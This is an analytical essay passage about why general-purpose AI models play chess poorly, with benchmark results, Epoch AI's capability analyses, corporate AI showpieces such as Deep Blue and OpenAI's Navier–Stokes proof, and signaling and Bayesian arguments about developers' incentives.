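Mészáros and colleagues' network was given the whole board each time. Working out the position from a list of moves is harder, but training helps there too. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports that models trained on small sets of games made 94.65% to 96.71% legal moves, while those trained on large sets made 99.75% to 99.98%. If errors were independent, a model with a 94.65% rate would make 40 legal moves in a row about 11% of the time, and one with a 99.98% rate would do so more than 99% of the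 time. The paper notes that a high share of legal moves does not prove that the model's representation of the board is sound.

*Chess-World-Model* (2026) supports that warning and provides the best evidence for an architectural limit. In it, networks predicted the complete state of the board after every move. At small and medium sizes, recurrent networks, which update a running memory at each step, did better than a transformer. Nearly all the networks soon scored close to the maximum on real games, but games of random legal moves exposed failures that real games did not. A transformer may therefore learn shortcuts that work in normal play, and need more training or a larger size to get past them.

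Commercial models are far larger and can also write out the position as they reason. GPT-5, the best model in the test by Wen and colleagues, had less trouble keeping track of the pieces than judging the position. With reasoning switched on, it correctly answered 97% of the questions about rules and board tracking, but only 40% of those that asked which side stood better, where guessing would score 20%. Some of its errors still involved misreading the board. This problem affected weaker models more, and giving Claude 3.5 Haiku a list of the pieces and their squares raised its overall score from 14.5% to 23.5%.

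Later models make the strong form of Marcus's view hard to maintain. He quoted a 2025 finding that general reasoning models showed no apparent progress in chess, but by October 2026 the best of them had reached strong amateur level. Marcus could reply that these models do well because writing out their reasoning gives them the explicit record they lack internally, and because the test gave them the current position on every turn. That reply has some force, but it implies that the limit is not fixed, since a developer can pay for more reasoning.

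His own best example from o3 also points to a narrower weakness in detecting danger to the king. The model tried to capture with a pinned pawn, which could not move without exposing its king to attack. All four illegal moves that the network of Mészáros and colleagues made on unfamiliar puzzles were of this kind, and nearly all of GPT-5's remaining errors on unfamiliar boards involved a king in check. The pieces may have moved in their normal ways in all these cases, but detecting danger to the king requires checking lines of attack across the whole board, which is harder than knowing how a knight moves.

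### Measuring an uneven profile

Calling a profile uneven requires a standard of comparison. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose human performance. For each task they calculate

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

and cut off z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill does not swamp the rest. Their jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these values across all tasks:

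J = √(average over tasks of (z − mean z)²)

A model that beats people by the same margin at everything, or trails them by the same margin, has a J of 0. In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on the AIME and 1.02 below it on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, which gives a J of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was above the average on both, by 2.29 on the AIME and 0.47 on ARC-AGI-1, for a J of 0.91. By this measure Google's newer model was more even, mainly because it had improved so much on the puzzles.

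Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration. The numbers also depend on which people the models are compared with. For mathematics, the comparison was with contest entrants, who are unusually good at it. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's J to about 2.

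Whether a model counts as strong or weak at chess also depends on the comparison. Mészáros and colleagues' network achieved a rating of 1550, which was near the middle of Lichess's players in bullet chess, the fastest form of the game. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2201 would therefore be strong compared with the site's ordinary users but weak compared with grandmasters. Much of the surprise at models' weak chess comes from comparing it with the play of chess engines or with the same models' ability in mathematics.

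The index describes a model's profile but doesn't explain it. Morris and colleagues suggest that more varied pretraining data might smooth a model's abilities, while reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards might make them more uneven. A developer could test this by calculating J before and after each stage of training. Outsiders usually see only the finished model, so they have to look for causes by comparing models.

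### One common factor and the remainder

General ability is the strongest alternative to commerce as an explanation of the whole profile. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, sets out a method for placing models and benchmarks on a single scale, with one number for a model's capability and another for a benchmark's difficulty. The single capability number predicts most benchmark scores well.

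Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further patterns with principal component analysis. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures the most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it resembles a measure of general ability.

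The next component, which Epoch named "Claudiness", was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Commercial attention would produce that pattern, since Anthropic earns much of its income from coding and business tasks. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found that most generations of Claude had done better at software engineering than their general scores predicted. The shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to within one point on the index for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic worked harder on mathematics or other training helped.

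The common factor could arise in either of two possible worlds that Epoch describes, and the scores would look much the same in both. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives every skill. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but customers want many of them and developers pay to improve them all at once. If the contingent world is closer to the truth, commercial effort produced much of the common factor too. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat better evidence.

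The figure of one half is also uncertain. Epoch AI filled gaps in the data with estimates based on similar cases, which can make scores look more orderly than they are. Including models from different years exaggerates the common factor further, because a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything. In a separate analysis, Epoch found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds and 0.79 between those of the same kind, and warned that a wide spread of release dates inflates such correlations.

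Other researchers have found more than one dimension. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) added human test-takers and fitted four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. The four-ability model predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. But only 6% of the possible test-taker and benchmark pairs had a score, and the model needed extra assumptions to produce one consistent set of abilities. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

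The four-ability model helps explain why machine profiles look odd to people. Most people find the abstract puzzles easy and the specialist science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern. Commercial incentives alone would not explain this, because neither task earns much directly. The supply of text is a better explanation, since models can be trained on far more science writing than any person could read.

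### Which causes the evidence can separate

The evidence rules out a lack of checkable tasks or data as the reason models play chess poorly. It also counts heavily against the claim that transformers cannot learn to follow the rules. Transformers may still learn to track and judge positions less efficiently than other designs, so that strong play takes more resources than the abundance of data would suggest. That would slow a developer's progress without preventing it.

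General ability clearly contributes, since OpenAI's larger GPT-4 models scored better on chess puzzles. But it cannot by itself explain why one model is much better at mathematics than at chess, because both draw on the same general ability. Developers' attention is a plausible reason for that difference, and Claude's profile shows that developers' priorities can affect benchmark scores. No published experiment shows how much of the chess gap would disappear if a developer made a serious effort to improve a model's chess, so there is no basis for putting a percentage on commerce's share.

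Future scores could still help distinguish targeted training from general progress. If a new model improves sharply on Epoch's chess puzzles but barely on Epoch's puzzles from an unnamed game, its developer probably trained it on chess. Similar gains on both would suggest general progress, although chess training might also help with the other game if the two are closely related.

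## Why developers pay for demonstrations that earn nothing directly

For decades, AI companies have paid for public demonstrations of capability that no customer buys. These demonstrations are the best evidence against the commercial explanation for AI models' weak chess. In September 2026 OpenAI set thousands of AI agents to work on some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, solved one that carried a million-dollar prize, and said it would not claim the money, so it doesn't need a paying customer before it attempts something hard. Companies have also used chess for such demonstrations since the 1990s, and Google now co-runs a public chess contest for general models.

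### Machines built for one game

IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch a year later, 3.5 to 2.5. The winning version had 30 ordinary processors and 480 custom chips that only did chess calculations, and it could analyse more than 200 million positions per second, according to Carlini. IBM refused Kasparov another match and retired the machine.

IBM did not sell Deep Blue, but it had built the machine on a line of computers that it sold to businesses, so the match also advertised those computers. The effect on sales is hard to estimate because IBM was recovering from a long slump for other reasons at the time. The company evidently liked the result, since it later paid for another demonstration, Watson, which beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

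In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind did not publish the project's cost, but the main multi-machine version described in its 2016 paper used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips.

AlphaGo's effect on later research is easier to trace than its effect on Google's income. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the basis of all modern chess engines. This is true of Leela Chess Zero but overstates AlphaZero's influence on Stockfish, whose neural network came from a shogi program. In 2024 DeepMind combined AlphaZero's learning method with a language model to make AlphaProof, which helped the company reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical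 Olympiad.

OpenAI chose *Dota 2*, an online game between two teams of five. In April 2019 its system, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions two games to none. Training took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day. OpenAI used the same training system to teach a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers.

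Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI three months after the *Dota 2* match. The timing suggests that the match may have influenced the decision, but so may the wide attention OpenAI had attracted that February with its language model GPT-2. It is also possible that neither did.

All three companies had to pay for a system that was useful for little besides its game. Recent demonstrations mostly use general models, which developers have already paid to train for other reasons, so a demonstration adds only the cost of running the model.

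### From olympiad medals to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly six-problem contest for school students. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a Google DeepMind system each solved five of the problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. According to Scientific American, 26 of the 630 human competitors scored higher.

OpenAI's researchers had not planned to take part but changed their minds after promising results in their own tests, according to the news report *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. The company said the model "wasn't a system built for math" and was the same kind of language model it trains for coding and science. It had three former medallists mark the answers and announced the score two days before Google announced its own. Neither company published the cost.

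By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented solutions or substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. Finding them took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens in total at GPT-5.6 Sol's public prices, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, read the figure as a limit for each problem, which would allow up to $20,000 altogether, but OpenAI's wording favours the lower total. Either sum is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but it covers only the problems that the model solved.

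Solving the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 took much more effort. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. OpenAI proved that a flow can do this when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which settles the problem as the institute had stated it.

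OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set agents to work on 1 September on all the open problems with Clay prizes and a few others. For the Navier–Stokes problem, it had some groups of agents try to prove that flows stay smooth and others try to prove that they can break down.

Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without internal friction (viscosity) in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them this solution. It periodically shared each group's most useful ideas with the others. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, finished roughly 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

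On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model. They fall into 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems, so roughly 9% led to a solution or some progress. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that almost every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

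### What the displays cost

OpenAI executives told reporters that solving Navier–Stokes had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). An outside estimate is similar. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calculates that the roughly 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens went into Navier–Stokes, so its share would be $6.5 million.

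The true cost could be lower, because public prices include a profit margin. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out everything the agents read and the unreleased model may have been more expensive to run than Astra. AInauten's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* reproduces a newsletter headline that puts the cost above $40 million. That would require a price per token about six times Astra's, so the lower estimates are easier to believe.

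| Demonstration | Known or estimated cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Several million dollars | Developing the machine |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Not published | |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | About 770 petaflop/s-days | Training, with no price given |
| Olympiad, 2025 | Not published | |
| Ten results, 2026 | Roughly $2,000 | Tokens for the successful solutions |
| Navier–Stokes, 2026 | "Millions of dollars", or about $6.5 million at public prices | Running the agents |
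| 722 manuscripts, 2026 | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result | The average result |

The figures for mathematics exclude the cost of training the model, which OpenAI would have trained anyway. Developers will sometimes spend far more per question than any ordinary customer would. Landymore reported in *OpenAI’s Latest AI Can Cost More Than $1,000 Per Query* that when OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI test in December 2024, the most powerful mode could cost well over $1,000 per puzzle.

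These sums would be large for a mathematics department, but they are small for OpenAI, which took in about $109 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. Even the $15 million estimate equals only a little over three hours of revenue. Saying that developers spend heavily on showpieces is therefore an overstatement, at least today. They do spend something, though, and computing power is scarce.

### Google's chess contest

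The demonstration most closely related to chess is Game Arena, a public platform where general-purpose models play games against one another. Google DeepMind runs it with Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data-science competitions. It opened in August 2025 with a chess tournament for eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, beating Kimi K2, o4-mini and, in the final, xAI's Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro came third after beating o4-mini 3.5–0.5, according to Chess.com's *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*. The grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura and Magnus Carlsen commentated.

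The tournament was an exhibition, and a separate ranking was based on more than 40 games between each pair of models. The models received the game as text, without tools or any check on whether their moves were legal. The organisers estimated that o3 played like a human rated 1686 and Grok 4 like one rated 1395, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. A player with that lead is expected to score about 84% of the points, so o3's clean sweep in the final was not especially surprising.

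Google gave several reasons for the project in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. Models may have memorised the answers to older tests, and tests in which people choose the better answer are subjective. A game has a clear winner and gets harder as the opponents improve, and observers can read the reasoning behind each move. Google also described the contest as part of its tradition of using games "to demonstrate complex AI capabilities", citing AlphaGo. It compared planning in a game with the thinking that science and business require.

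In its announcement, Google wrote that engines such as Stockfish would beat every leading general model. It said the immediate challenge for the models was to close this gap, and it hoped they would eventually play better than anything does now. Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes a launch post that described the models' performance at games as "not very well atm!".

Google, one of the largest AI developers, has said publicly that it wants general models to get better at chess, which is evidence against the claim that developers don't care about the game. But Google could want this without training for it, and it has not announced any special chess training for Gemini.

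By February 2026 Google's position had improved. Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in the chess table, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 generation. Kelly presented the gain as a sign of how fast models were progressing. Google also added poker and the party game Werewolf, and promoted all three games with three days of livestreams featuring Nakamura and well-known poker players. The last broadcast included a chess match between the two Gemini 3 models.

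Google therefore helps run a contest that its own models lead. It probably didn't bias the results, since its best model had finished behind two rivals six months earlier and the code that connects models to the games is public. Gemini models also lead rankings run by others. In April 2026 they topped both versions of the chess leaderboard that Doroshenko tracked, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first among the general models in the Princeton tests.

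A conflict of interest is more likely to affect publicity than scores. A company can decide which games to add and when to hire a famous commentator, and it has more reason to do so when it is winning. Google said it added games because chess players can see the whole board, whereas real decisions involve hidden information. Demis Hassabis said that the industry needed more rigorous tests, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. These statements may be sincere, but they also suited a company whose models were ahead.

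Google has kept its lead with its next generation of models, at least on one independent table. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first among language models at 2243, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2178. These ratings are based on 13 and 18 games respectively, with a margin of error of about 200 points either way, so the order of the two could easily be wrong.

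Game Arena is also very cheap by the standards of this business. Eight models make 28 pairs, and 40 games per pair make 1,120 games. If each side's moves cost $15 a game, the price of a high-effort game with GPT-5.6 Sol, all the games would cost about $34,000, before any payment to commentators. Google is paying to show how well its models already play, so we can't tell from the contest whether it would pay to make them play better.

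### When a display is informative

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an expensive and otherwise useless activity can convey information. His example was education. Suppose one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2, but employers cannot tell them apart. A year of study costs the less able workers 1 and the more able workers only ½, because they find it easier. Employers offer 2 to anyone with at least *y* years of study and 1 to everyone else.

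Suppose a qualification takes *y* years of study and raises a worker's pay by 1. Studying costs less able workers *y*, so they will not bother if *y* is more than 1. It costs abler workers ½*y*, so they will still find it worthwhile if *y* is less than 2. Any requirement between one and two years therefore sorts the workers correctly, even if they learn nothing useful. This works only because the same qualification costs the less able workers more.

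For AI developers the condition is

cost to the stronger developer < benefit of looking stronger < cost to the weaker developer

Suppose investors and customers would reward a developer with $50 million for appearing to have the best model. A demonstration costs the developer with the best model $15 million, while a rival with a weaker model would need ten times as much computing, at a cost of $150 million. Only the stronger developer would pay, so outsiders could tell which model is better. If the reward were $200 million, both would pay and outsiders could no longer tell them apart. The same would happen with a $50 million reward if the rival could copy the demonstration for $20 million.

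How convincing a display is therefore depends on how hard it would be for rivals to match, rather than on how much the developer spent. A $2,000 result can be excellent evidence of strength if rivals would need $2 million to match it, but even a $10 million result is poor evidence if every large company could do the same. The olympiad scores separated OpenAI and Google from developers whose models could not reach 35 points, but did not show which of the two was ahead.

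Anthropic's Levent Alpöge tested OpenAI's ten results in this way. He said that Claude Fable, which was already publicly available, reproduced about half of them within 24 hours from a generic prompt and without internet access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. If so, those results were poor evidence that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic. eWeek points out that the comparison isn't quite fair. Knowing which problems a model can solve before choosing them helps a great deal, and Alpöge works for a competitor of OpenAI.

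Failed attempts matter for the same reason. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 families of results. A rival whose model was a quarter as likely to succeed could get as many by trying about 16,000 problems and not reporting the failures. The rival would pay about four times as much. Spence's signaling model depends on this kind of cost difference, but outsiders could not see it.

OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts in October. It had not done so for the ten results, although its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. Constantin reports that in September a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. The mathematicians were concerned about fairness to their colleagues elsewhere, but investors and customers could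 use the same numbers to judge how strong a signal each result was. OpenAI partly complied by reporting the computing used, measured in hours of ChatGPT Pro.

A high chess rating would be informative only if weaker developers could not get an equally high one with a free engine and some extra training.

### What the companies get in return

OpenAI's stated reasons are to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, to build better tools for scientists by evaluating its unreleased models on mathematics, and to advance knowledge through the results. Its announcements of the Navier–Stokes proof and the 722 manuscripts don't mention investors or hiring.

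Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a more competitive reason for working on Navier–Stokes. The company had heard a rumour that Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematics problem, and he wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too," according to Axios. OpenAI says it heard the rumour on 1 September, the day the work began. Willison, an outsider, concluded that OpenAI saw an opportunity to show off its latest model. His explanation fits the dates well, though they are also consistent with curiosity.

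**Investors** are the most obvious audience for such displays. OpenAI still spends far more than it earns, and it can do so only while it keeps raising money. If a display improved the terms of a $10 billion investment by 1%, it would be worth $100 million to the existing owners, several times the estimated cost of the Navier–Stokes effort. The 1% is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real effect.

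There is some evidence that investors notice such demonstrations. After the olympiad, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital interviewed the three researchers behind OpenAI's result in *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Introducing them, the host called the gold "one of the most important milestones". But Sequoia already owned part of OpenAI, so it had its own reasons to publicise the achievement.

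**Recruitment** is the benefit with the least evidence. A mathematician would plausibly rather join a company that solves famous problems, and Anthropic's employment of Alpöge shows that AI companies do hire research mathematicians. But no developer has published figures on job applications before and after a demonstration. Hiring may also lead to the demonstrations, since a company that hires mathematicians will have people who want to work on mathematics.

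**Customers** appear more directly in the announcements. When OpenAI introduced its ten results, it reminded readers that it was offering 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. In October it said it was working to release the model behind the 722 manuscripts. Free access earns nothing at first, but researchers get used to the models, and they or their universities may later pay to keep using them. The manuscripts advertised the new model before anybody could buy it.

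Demonstrations can also put customers off. The New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on closely related problems with Alpöge, using OpenAI's Codex among other tools. He asked whether his private material had helped OpenAI's model. OpenAI said that nobody had looked at his data, but that it could not rule out an indirect benefit from training on anonymised usage. A researcher with an unpublished idea now has a reason to hesitate before typing it into ChatGPT, which OpenAI presumably did not foresee.

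The best-documented benefit of these demonstrations is research methods that developers can reuse. The Decoder cites the OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek as saying that the reinforcement learning system behind OpenAI's olympiad model also helped train ChatGPT Agent, a commercial product. The system also helped train a model that came second in a programming contest. DeepMind reused AlphaGo's methods in AlphaZero and AlphaProof, and OpenAI reused those of OpenAI Five in its robot hand.

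The olympiad case is weaker evidence against the commercial explanation than it first appears. OpenAI was developing a general training method with obvious uses in its products, and entered the contest once the method seemed to work, so the medal was closer to a by-product of commercial research than a separate project. Deep Blue is stronger evidence against the explanation, because IBM designed hundreds of chips that could only play chess.

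### Whether this is commercial spending after all

Defenders of the commercial explanation argue that a demonstration serves as advertising, recruitment and research, all of which companies fund because they expect to earn the money back. This argument is persuasive for the recent cases, in which the demonstrations cost little and the possible gains were enormous. It also fits the economic model of a training budget, in which a task's value includes reputation and transfer as well as revenue.

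Nobody can observe what reputation is worth, which makes it hard to test the claim that developers do what serves their business. If a developer stages a demonstration, defenders of the claim can say the publicity must have been valuable, and if it doesn't, they can say the publicity wasn't valuable enough. Because the claim fits both outcomes equally well, it explains neither and is close to a tautology.

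The reply is less empty if its defenders say in advance what they would not expect to see. For example, a company that paid for publicity should lose interest once a display stops attracting attention or no longer sets the company apart. The record supports this. IBM retired Deep Blue after one victory, DeepMind withdrew AlphaGo from competition in 2017 after it had beaten the world's top-ranked player, and OpenAI ended its *Dota 2* events after defeating the champions. A company motivated mainly by love of the game would have had no reason to stop so soon, but a research team that had answered its question would also have had a reason to stop.

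If developers stage demonstrations for commercial reasons, they should also time them to respond to rivals and to coincide with product launches. OpenAI's reaction to the Anthropic rumour fits the first prediction, and its October release partly fits the second. But rivalry between proud researchers would produce similar timing, so we can't tell from the dates whether the motive was money.

The clearest evidence against the reply would be an expensive project with no audience and no use in any product. None of the famous demonstrations qualifies, since all of them were meant to attract publicity. The chess games in GPT-4's training data come closer, because OpenAI sold no chess product and did not advertise the games. Defenders of the reply can say at most that the games cost very little, but they then concede that a cheap ability can get into a model without any commercial reason.

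The commercial explanation therefore still rules out some outcomes if it is limited to large commitments and counts publicity as a return. It then predicts that a task without customers has to compete with other possible showpieces for money and staff, not that developers will ignore it merely because nobody pays for it. For OpenAI in September 2026, those other showpieces included a 90-year-old problem that it could solve at a cost of perhaps an hour or two of revenue, with coverage in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

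## What the lack of a chess showpiece does and does not show

OpenAI and Google both pay for displays that have no customers, yet neither has announced a general model that plays chess like a grandmaster. People who think chess is hard for these models argue as follows:

1. Developers fund public demonstrations of what their models can do.
2. A general model that played at grandmaster level would make a clear demonstration.
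3. No developer has announced one.
4. So building one is probably hard.

The conclusion follows only if a developer able to build such a model would have bothered to show it, and that assumption is missing from the list.

### What exactly is missing

As of December 2026, the claim that nobody has announced such a model is true only if "general model" is defined fairly narrowly. Google DeepMind alone has published two systems that would make a looser version of the claim false. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes the network that learned from Stockfish's scores and plays only chess.

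*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* comes closer, because its language model reached grandmaster level without calling an outside engine. In one of DeepMind's two methods, the model guided a search program and evaluated the resulting positions itself. In the other, it wrote out a tree of possible continuations as text and then picked a move. But the model was a research system, not a product, and DeepMind had pretrained it on material about the games.

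Princeton's Queen, which contains a chess network, also plays near grandmaster level. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that this network is rated 2987 on its own, 290 points above the complete system. Queen would therefore score about 16% against the network alone.

A general model can also write a chess engine for itself. In the blog post *ChatGPT is about FIDE 1600*, ChatGPT played Stockfish at rising levels, winning some early games and losing every game from level 5 up. When the blogger asked how it had played, ChatGPT replied, roughly, that it had written a Python program to choose the moves, so the results measured that program's play.

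The missing showpiece is a general model on sale that plays at grandmaster level without an engine, whether built in, called as a tool or written by the model for the game. The highest public rating for a general model, Gemini 4 Carbon's 2243, is nearly 500 points below the median grandmaster's on the same website. A developer may have a stronger model that it has not released, but the argument is about what developers announce.

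### How far silence should shift the odds

Call the task "easy" if a developer could bring a general model to grandmaster strength at modest cost and without harming its other abilities. Let p be the probability of "easy" before considering the silence, and b the probability that, if the task is easy, some developer would have shown such a model by now. If a hard task always produces silence, Bayes' rule gives

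probability of "easy" after silence = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + 1 − p)

These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Assume a 50% prior probability that a developer is able to build a chess showpiece. If an able developer had a 10% chance of bothering to build one, the lack of a showpiece would lower that probability to 0.45 / 0.95, or 47%. If the chance were 80%, the probability would fall to 0.10 / 0.60, or 17%.

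| Probability of "easy" beforehand | After silence, if b = 10% | If b = 50% | If b = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 17% |
| 80% | 78% | 67% | 44% |

Two people with the same opinion of language models can therefore draw very different conclusions from the lack of a chess showpiece, because they disagree about companies' motives. More chess results would not settle that disagreement.

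Having several developers strengthens the argument. If five companies could each build a chess showpiece and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and seeing none lowers the probability that it is easy from 50% to 37%. But the companies' decisions are not independent, because they compete for the same customers and read the same news. If one thinks a chess display is a waste of computing power, the others probably do too.

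How long the task has been easy also matters. GPT-4's developers could not have used the training methods of 2026, so three years without a showpiece do not mean that developers declined an easy project for three years. If the task became easy only this summer, they have passed it up for only a few months, and b should be small.

Developers may also be more willing to attempt a chess showpiece if it is hard, because success would be more impressive. OpenAI attempted the Navier–Stokes problem partly for this reason. A chess result that every rival could copy within weeks would not impress people for long. Suppose developers had a 10% chance of producing a showpiece if it were easy, and a 30% chance if it were hard but possible. The probability of seeing no showpiece would then be 90% in the first case and 70% in the second, so seeing none would raise the probability that the task is easy from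 50% to 56%. The true figures may be different, but the lack of a showpiece is evidence of difficulty only if developers are more likely to show off an easy result than a hard one.

### Would an able developer bother?

The main reason to doubt the value of a chess showpiece is that computers have beaten the world's best players since 1997. A developer would have to make the subtle case that its achievement was new because the winner was a language model, played without a chess engine and could also do other work, such as accounting. Even Epoch AI, which maintains a chess test, writes that "the broader significance of chess is low".

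Developers can also advertise results on newer tests. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a computer-security test. It also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. A company that wants to advertise game-playing can use that score, which, unlike a chess result, isn't overshadowed by an inexpensive engine that plays better. By November the emphasis was on office work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises "a new standard for professional work", and none of its section headings concerns games.

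On the other hand, failures at chess are embarrassing, as the Atari match showed. OpenAI had another reminder in October 2026, when a ChatGPT commercial showed the footballer Lionel Messi asking the chatbot to teach him an opening. Singh reported in *Messi Asks ChatGPT for an Opening. The Internet Finds a Blunder* (2026) that the kings and queens stood on each other's squares in the Instagram version. A designer may have drawn that board, so the mistake is weak evidence of how well the model plays. Still, whoever commissioned the film thought that chess would help sell ChatGPT to ordinary people. But they were selling it as a patient teacher for beginners, which doesn't require playing like a grandmaster.

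Games still attract readers too. In October, the Tom's Hardware article *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra got through a beginners' area of the online game *World of Warcraft* in 40 minutes without its character dying. This would not be difficult for a person, but the model played without seeing the screen, by reading the data that the game's server sent.

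Chess can still make news when the method is unusual. The Polish games site GRYOnline.pl reported that Carlini's 1995 computer could crush Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen with new software, in *30-letni Pentium Pro dzięki nowemu oprogramowaniu mógłby dziś rozgromić Kasparowa i Carlsena*. A chatbot that beat a grandmaster without an engine would also be unusual, and would probably make a better story.

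Google is the strongest counterexample to the view that developers simply don't care about chess. It co-runs a chess contest for general models, has said it wants them to close the gap with engines, and employs the researchers who got a language model to grandmaster level. If the remaining work were easy, Google would have had the motive and the method to do it, and a place to show the result. Yet its best models still play at the level of strong amateurs. The method may not carry over to a model that has to do everything else as well, or Google may think an engine is good enough for anyone who wants strong moves.

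Suppose Google had a one-in-three chance of producing a showpiece if the task were easy, and four other developers had a 10% chance each. If their decisions are independent, b is 56%, and the lack of a showpiece modestly lowers the probability that the task is easy, from 50% to 30%. The DeepMind results are a reason to start above 50%, because they show that a language model can reach this level when chess is a large part of its training. If we start at 80%, the probability falls to 64%.

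### When silence is an admission

Economists have a stronger argument for distrusting a seller's silence. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that when sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, nearly all of them will, and buyers can assume that any who stay silent have the worst goods.

Suppose five developers know their models' chess ratings, which are 1800, 2000, 2200, 2400 and 2600. Each can publish its rating or keep quiet, but cannot lie. If they all keep quiet, customers assume each model is at the average, 2200. The developers at 2400 and 2600 gain by publishing, so they do. Customers now know that the remaining models are at 2200 or below and assume 2000, so the developer at 2200 publishes too. The average of the remaining two is 1900, so the developer at 2000 publishes. Customers can then infer that the one developer still keeping quiet has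 the lowest rating.

Google's behavior looks a little like this, since the company advertised its models' chess ranking when they were in first place. But the argument depends on conditions that often don't hold.

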